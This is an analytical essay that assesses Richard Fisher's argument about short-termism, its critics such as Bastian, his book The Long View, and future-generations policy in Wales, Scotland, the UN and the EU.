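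Bastian calls the clock an example of "chronowashing". The word is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment to distract from its poor record. She contrasts the clock with Amazon, the source of Bezos's fortune. In 2021, ITV News found that a British Amazon warehouse was destroying millions of unsold items. Bastian blames Amazon's storage charges, which make it unprofitable for sellers to keep slow-selling stock. She also points to one-click ordering, which encourages impulse buying, and to warehouse staff who work at high speed on insecure contracts. By her calculation, an Amazon delivery driver would have to work for at least 1,346 years to earn the clock's $42 million budget.

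The driver's 1,346 years vividly measure inequality, but they do not show whether the clock makes anyone think further ahead. Bastian's comparison with MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, is more relevant to that question. In June 2021 Scott announced that she had given more than $2.7 billion to organisations working in areas such as education and the arts, and let them decide how to spend it. Many had operated for years without knowing whether they would have money in two months. Scott hoped they could now hire people knowing they could pay them for the next five years. Bastian has reservations about Scott too, but the example suggests that a secure income may help people plan further ahead more reliably than a symbol does.

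Bastian's criticism of Amazon supports part of Fisher's diagnosis. A storage charge that pushes sellers to destroy slow-moving goods is a good example of what Fisher calls a temporal stress. Bastian objects to one remedy, the clock, and to the man paying for it, but she assumes that Amazon's short-term habits do real harm.

When Robinson writes that "we" will not see the damage for decades, Bastian asks who "we" are. In 1991, delegates to an environmental summit of people of colour in the United States were already demanding protection from toxic waste and nuclear testing. Pollution caused nine million premature deaths in 2019, about one in six deaths worldwide. Bastian thinks people who call such damage a future problem overlook those it has already hurt, disproportionately people of colour and Indigenous peoples. She thinks the powerful fail to act because these victims don't matter to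 them, and that thinking further ahead would not change this.

A distinction Fisher drew after the essay offers a partial answer. Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023) quotes his definitions. To be "time-blinkered" is to be short-termist without realising it, through "a lack of awareness of long-term consequences and responsibilities". To be "present-minded" is to focus on the present deliberately, whether to deal with an emergency or to enjoy life. Fisher thinks this second attitude is healthy. In *We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond* (Ivan, 2023), he recalls that when his son was stillborn, he needed to be present for his family and deal with the immediate crisis. Ivan also reports that he argues for thinking about the future without neglecting inequality or homelessness.

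Fisher is not asking anyone to ignore people who are suffering now. But the distinction does not answer Bastian's main point, because it leaves out people who knowingly cause harm. For example, a factory owner may know that his fumes are giving children asthma this year in a poor district where he does not live. He is not time-blinkered, because he understands the consequences, and he is not present-minded in the sense Fisher approves of, because he is doing nothing about an urgent problem. Teaching him to think about 2100 would not help the children, but fining him might.

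Fisher's psychological explanation also fits pollution poorly. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Book Review* of his later book, he thinks politicians feel less motivated to act on long-term problems because present suffering is more vivid than future suffering. Yet pollution continues even though it killed nine million people in a single year. How vivid suffering seems may depend on who is suffering as well as when.

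Bastian goes too far, though, when she calls the contrast between short-term and long-term thinking a "patent misdirection". Some harms fall mainly on later generations, such as a leak from nuclear waste centuries after its burial, and she accepts that attention to long-term effects is useful in specific contexts. Time also seems to matter when inequality is an unlikely explanation. In the pension experiment by Jacobs and Matthews, people supported reform less when the shortfall was further away, even though the pension system serves most of the population. But the effect was modest, so Bastian's explanation could still matter a great deal alongside Fisher's.

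## What became of the essay and its idea?

Thirteen more essays followed Fisher's in "Deep Civilisation", but judging by their titles, few dealt with short-termism itself. Sandberg's list includes Tom Chatfield on how technology evolves alongside people, Mico Tatalovic on the future of life on Earth and David Robson on whether human intelligence has peaked. Two came closer to Fisher's remedies. Ella Saltmarshe and Beatrice Pembroke wrote about how art and culture can help people rethink time, and Alexander Rose, executive director of the Long Now Foundation, wrote about how to build something that lasts 10,000 years.

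The series closed with Sandberg's essay "The greatest long-term threats facing humanity". The plural "threats" doesn't quite fit with Fisher's opening essay, which had named a single greatest threat. In his note about the series, Sandberg found the far future more disturbing than the far past because it is "moving and indefinite", but he thought this also left people some freedom to shape it.

BBC Future took the theme to the Hay Festival in 2019. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *BBC Future at Hay Festival* (2019), the panel was to discuss how to tackle society's short-termism and what it might take to reconsider the well-being of future generations. Krznaric sat alongside Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of the Centre, and Sophie Howe, the future generations commissioner for Wales, whose job under Welsh law was to make public bodies think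 ahead.

### Fisher's book

After his MIT fellowship in 2019–20, Fisher wrote an essay for MIT Technology Review, "Humanity is stuck in short-term thinking. Here's how we escape", and started a newsletter, The Long-termist's Field Guide. The Long Now Foundation enjoyed the newsletter's glossary, in which Fisher listed the different lengths of time people mean by "long" and invited readers to add their own terms. The newsletter is now called The Long View: A Field Guide. Fisher may have dropped "long-termist" because he changed his mind, or just to match the title of his book.

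That book, *The Long View*, came out in March 2023. In it Fisher answers the question he took to MIT by arguing that short-termism is largely cultural rather than innate. He traces it from the Industrial Revolution, which put more and more people on synchronised working hours, to quarterly targets and sensational online news. He also looks for societies that thought further ahead. *The Psychologist*, a British magazine, illustrates the argument with cathedrals, Stonehenge and the Great Wall of China, whose builders had less expectation of living to see the results.

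Monuments are a biased sample, however, because the cathedrals that took two centuries are still visible and the granaries that medieval towns never built are not. A wall against raiders may also protect some people soon after the first stretch goes up. These examples show that human nature does not prevent people from organising work across generations, but not that earlier societies were generally more patient than ours.

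The book also covers "shifting baseline syndrome", a psychological obstacle in which each generation treats the environment it grew up with as normal. If a river loses a third of its fish in every generation, only about 30% remain after three generations, yet no generation has seen more than a third disappear. This problem is separate from impatience, because people who care deeply about the future could still underestimate the loss. Better records would help, and so might attention to the past, which Fisher thinks people need as much as foresight.

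Another remedy he suggests is to speak of the "deep" or "long" future rather than the "distant" or "far" future, because words for physical distance make later generations seem remote. This is easy to try, but it is hard to see how anyone would detect its effect on a government's budget.

*The Long View* contains little policy. Fisher discusses nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, and gives most attention to ecological collapse, but he sets out no concrete measures for governments to take. Krznaric is more definite in *The Good Ancestor*, where he calls for official guardians for future people, citizens' assemblies with powers of enforcement, and a tax on shares that varies with how long investors hold them. He also wants to give up perpetual growth, whereas Fisher thinks reform can make capitalism less short-sighted. The lack of policy weakens Fisher's case, because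 several of the causes he names are rules and incentives.

Reviewers still liked the book. On his website Fisher quotes Josh Glancy, who called it an "erudite survey" in the Sunday Times and hoped that politicians would read it, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who found it "sprawling in its coverage, but clear throughout". Authors tend to quote only favourable reviews on their websites, but a review in the NZ Herald was also warm, welcoming the book as an "antidote to doomism". The Association of Professional Futurists gave it an award for significant work published in 2023. Fisher has since left the BBC and is now a senior editor at Aeon, a magazine of long essays, and an honorary professor at University College London.

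### Long-mindedness and longtermism

The NZ Herald review describes the book as focused on the growing longtermism movement. Fisher covers that movement, but he had taken care to distinguish his own view from it.

Longtermists often argue from the number of lives at stake. Suppose 8 billion people are alive today and 8 trillion more will live if humanity avoids extinction. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point then adds 8 billion to the expected number of future lives, as many as there are people alive now. If every life counts equally, a tiny gain in safety can outweigh almost anything a government might do for its present citizens.

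Fisher accepts that this is a novel way of looking at ethical priorities, but his own term, long-mindedness, means something "broader than a calculation about the hypothetical unborn". It starts from people's relationships with those around them and with their predecessors. Many of his examples are traditions. Zoroastrians protect an everlasting flame, Shinto followers have been rebuilding the Jingu shrine for more than 1,300 years, and a poem in the streets of Utrecht grows by one letter every Saturday. He argues that someone who sees herself as part of a chain of ancestors and descendants will stop thinking of future people as strangers.

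This may well move people who aren't moved by the arithmetic, and it avoids the conclusion that people alive today hardly matter. But it gives less help with hard choices. A mayor with £10 million might have to choose between strengthening a flood wall that will protect her city's grandchildren and paying for disease surveillance that slightly lowers the chance of a pandemic killing billions. If she is long-minded, she has a reason to care about both but no method for choosing between them, whereas a longtermist could at least try to compare them. Traditions also tend to preserve things that people already value, and there are none for dealing with new threats such as engineered viruses.

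Concern for the future may also weaken over more generations. In Barnfield's experiment, support fell further when the benefits would come long after people's own deaths, as one would expect if this concern follows family ties. Long-mindedness might therefore help people living in 2100 more than those living in 2500.

Fisher also criticised longtermism in an article for Vox. In a passage quoted by The Good Men Project, he suggests that its "apparently zero-sum framing" of present needs against future needs helps explain why it has been so controversial. Budgets do force such choices. But Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case suggests that the conflict is smaller than it looks for dangers that could arrive soon.

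### Influence or resemblance?

Most of the essay's documented publicity came from people and groups whose work it discusses, such as Baum and the Long Now Foundation. There is much less evidence that it changed the mind of anyone without such a connection.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) post *Short-termism* (2021) resembles Fisher's essay but never mentions him or the essay. Its full title, "Short-termism - the greatest threat for our future?", is very close to Fisher's. It blames short-termism on round-the-clock news, terms of office and company quarters, and it brings up "mental time travel", a phrase Fisher had used in an interview the year before. Treating these similarities as evidence of influence could overstate the essay's reach.

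The UNDP post's author may have read Fisher's essay, but "mental time travel" is an established term in psychology, and Fisher's own coinage, "temporal stresses", does not appear in the post. Shared sources could explain the other similarities. UNDP cites the sociologist Elise Boulding, who warned of "temporal exhaustion" in 1978. She thought that people left breathless by coping with the present had no energy to imagine the future, and she proposed thinking of the present as two hundred years long, from a century ago to a century ahead. The diagnosis was at least forty years old when Fisher wrote, so two writers could easily have arrived at it separately.

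### The Welsh law after ten years

Governments had also begun to act before the essay appeared. Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, so Fisher's essay did not prompt it. The Act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and to work towards seven goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales. They must also weigh long-term needs, try to prevent problems, and involve the people affected. A commissioner advises them and reviews what they do.

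The Act's effects are hard to establish, even in a prominent case. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to build a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport. Howe welcomed the decision in a statement (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019) and recalled warning that the road was a "short-term, 20th century solution" out of keeping with the Act. According to Thomas, in *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road 'off the table'*, a new government under a different party stood by the decision in June 2026, though it will consider other road schemes. But Drakeford refused the road on environmental grounds, and might have done so without the Act.

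Howe and other witnesses raised this problem of causation when a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, examined the law. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) also draws on conversations with nearly 350 citizens, few of whom knew much about the Act. They liked its aims once someone had explained them, but more often than not felt that public bodies ignored their views. The committee found good practice in places but little change across the system. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, and Audit Wales quotes him urging public bodies to treat the Act's principle as a matter of value for money.

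One witness, the Institute of Welsh Affairs, warned of "future-generations washing", in which an organisation adopts the language of the Act but carries on as before. This is similar to Bastian's charge of chronowashing, but it concerns public bodies that have a legal duty to improve.

Figures more favourable to the Act need some care. Sangha, in *How and why UK politics must embrace long-termism*, a report for the Fairness Foundation, lists among the Act's successes a 21% fall in household consumption emissions between 2001 and 2019, but fourteen of those eighteen years came before the Act. A better test would compare Welsh public bodies with similar ones in England, before and after 2015, on something the law was supposed to change, such as the share of spending that goes on prevention.

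The Act seems to have done least for prevention. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that Wales had cut funding for preventive health measures while its health service struggled with acute care. The commissioner's 2025 report called this "an act of collective self-sabotage". The American disaster studies would lead one to expect such cuts, because patients know when they are waiting for treatment but don't know whom to credit for a disease they never developed, such as diabetes.

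The commissioner has few means of forcing public bodies to act. Calvin Jones, an academic who gave evidence to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, pointed out that an office with £1.6 million a year is trying to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. An accounting rule also stops the commissioner from carrying over reserves from one year to the next to pay for formal reviews of public bodies. The committee wants the government to fix this, and to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court.

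Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, must now make those decisions. It won 43 of the 96 seats in May 2026 and planned to govern as a minority (Markson, 2026). In *Focussing on our priorities*, the party had complained that the Act too often produced overlapping plans instead of results, and had promised to review it. The Welsh Government's plan for its first 100 days does not include that review, though the committee had allowed until June 2027 for draft findings.

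Under the plan, officials are also to explore a separate line for preventive spending in the 2027–28 budget, which may matter more. Like the dedicated funds that Jacobs and Matthews studied, a separate line would make it easier to see when ministers divert the money to something more urgent, though it would not stop them.

### Other governments

Attempts to copy the Welsh model elsewhere in Britain have made little progress. In 2025, Sangha proposed a commissioner for the whole United Kingdom and a national dialogue in which the public would discuss the future it wants. When asked in a parliamentary question that spring about the merits of such a commissioner, the minister mainly listed policies for children, then said that the Cabinet Office had made no specific assessment of the idea (Parallel Parliament, *Departmental Responsibilities*, 2025).

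Scotland came closer when Sarah Boyack, a member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a bill in March 2025 to create a commissioner and make public bodies take account of sustainable development. In January 2026, the Parliament rejected the bill's general principles by 91 votes to 25. According to North Edinburgh News' *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill*, the governing Scottish National Party had promised such a law in its manifesto and consulted on its own version in 2023, then dropped that version and opposed hers. Boyack's bill would not have raised taxes or closed a coal mine, so its defeat does not fit the usual explanation that voters punish foresight.

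In September 2024, world leaders at the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and "took note" of a proposal for a special envoy to promote it. Within weeks, a senior UN official said the Secretary-General intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". But the member states' budget committee refused to fund the post in June 2025, according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). The UN's official progress page for the proposal, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the organisation's finances.

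Some quieter work continues. The UN planned a network of staff across its agencies who would be responsible for future generations, and Jamaica and the Netherlands have gathered a group of sympathetic states. SOIF's *One Year in Practice*, a progress report by advocates of the Declaration, also points to a Dutch "Generation Test" for checking whether policies are fair between generations.

Tilbury contrasts the stalled envoy proposal with the European Union, where the Commission adopted a strategy on intergenerational fairness in March 2026. The Commission will screen major proposals for their effects on young people and develop an index of inequality between generations. Tilbury advises the Commission on future generations, so she is not an impartial judge. *Europe's first Intergenerational Fairness Strategy falls short on action* (2026), from the campaign group The Good Lobby, is more critical.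 The Commission has promised a progress report in early 2028, and the UN General Assembly will review its own Declaration later that year.
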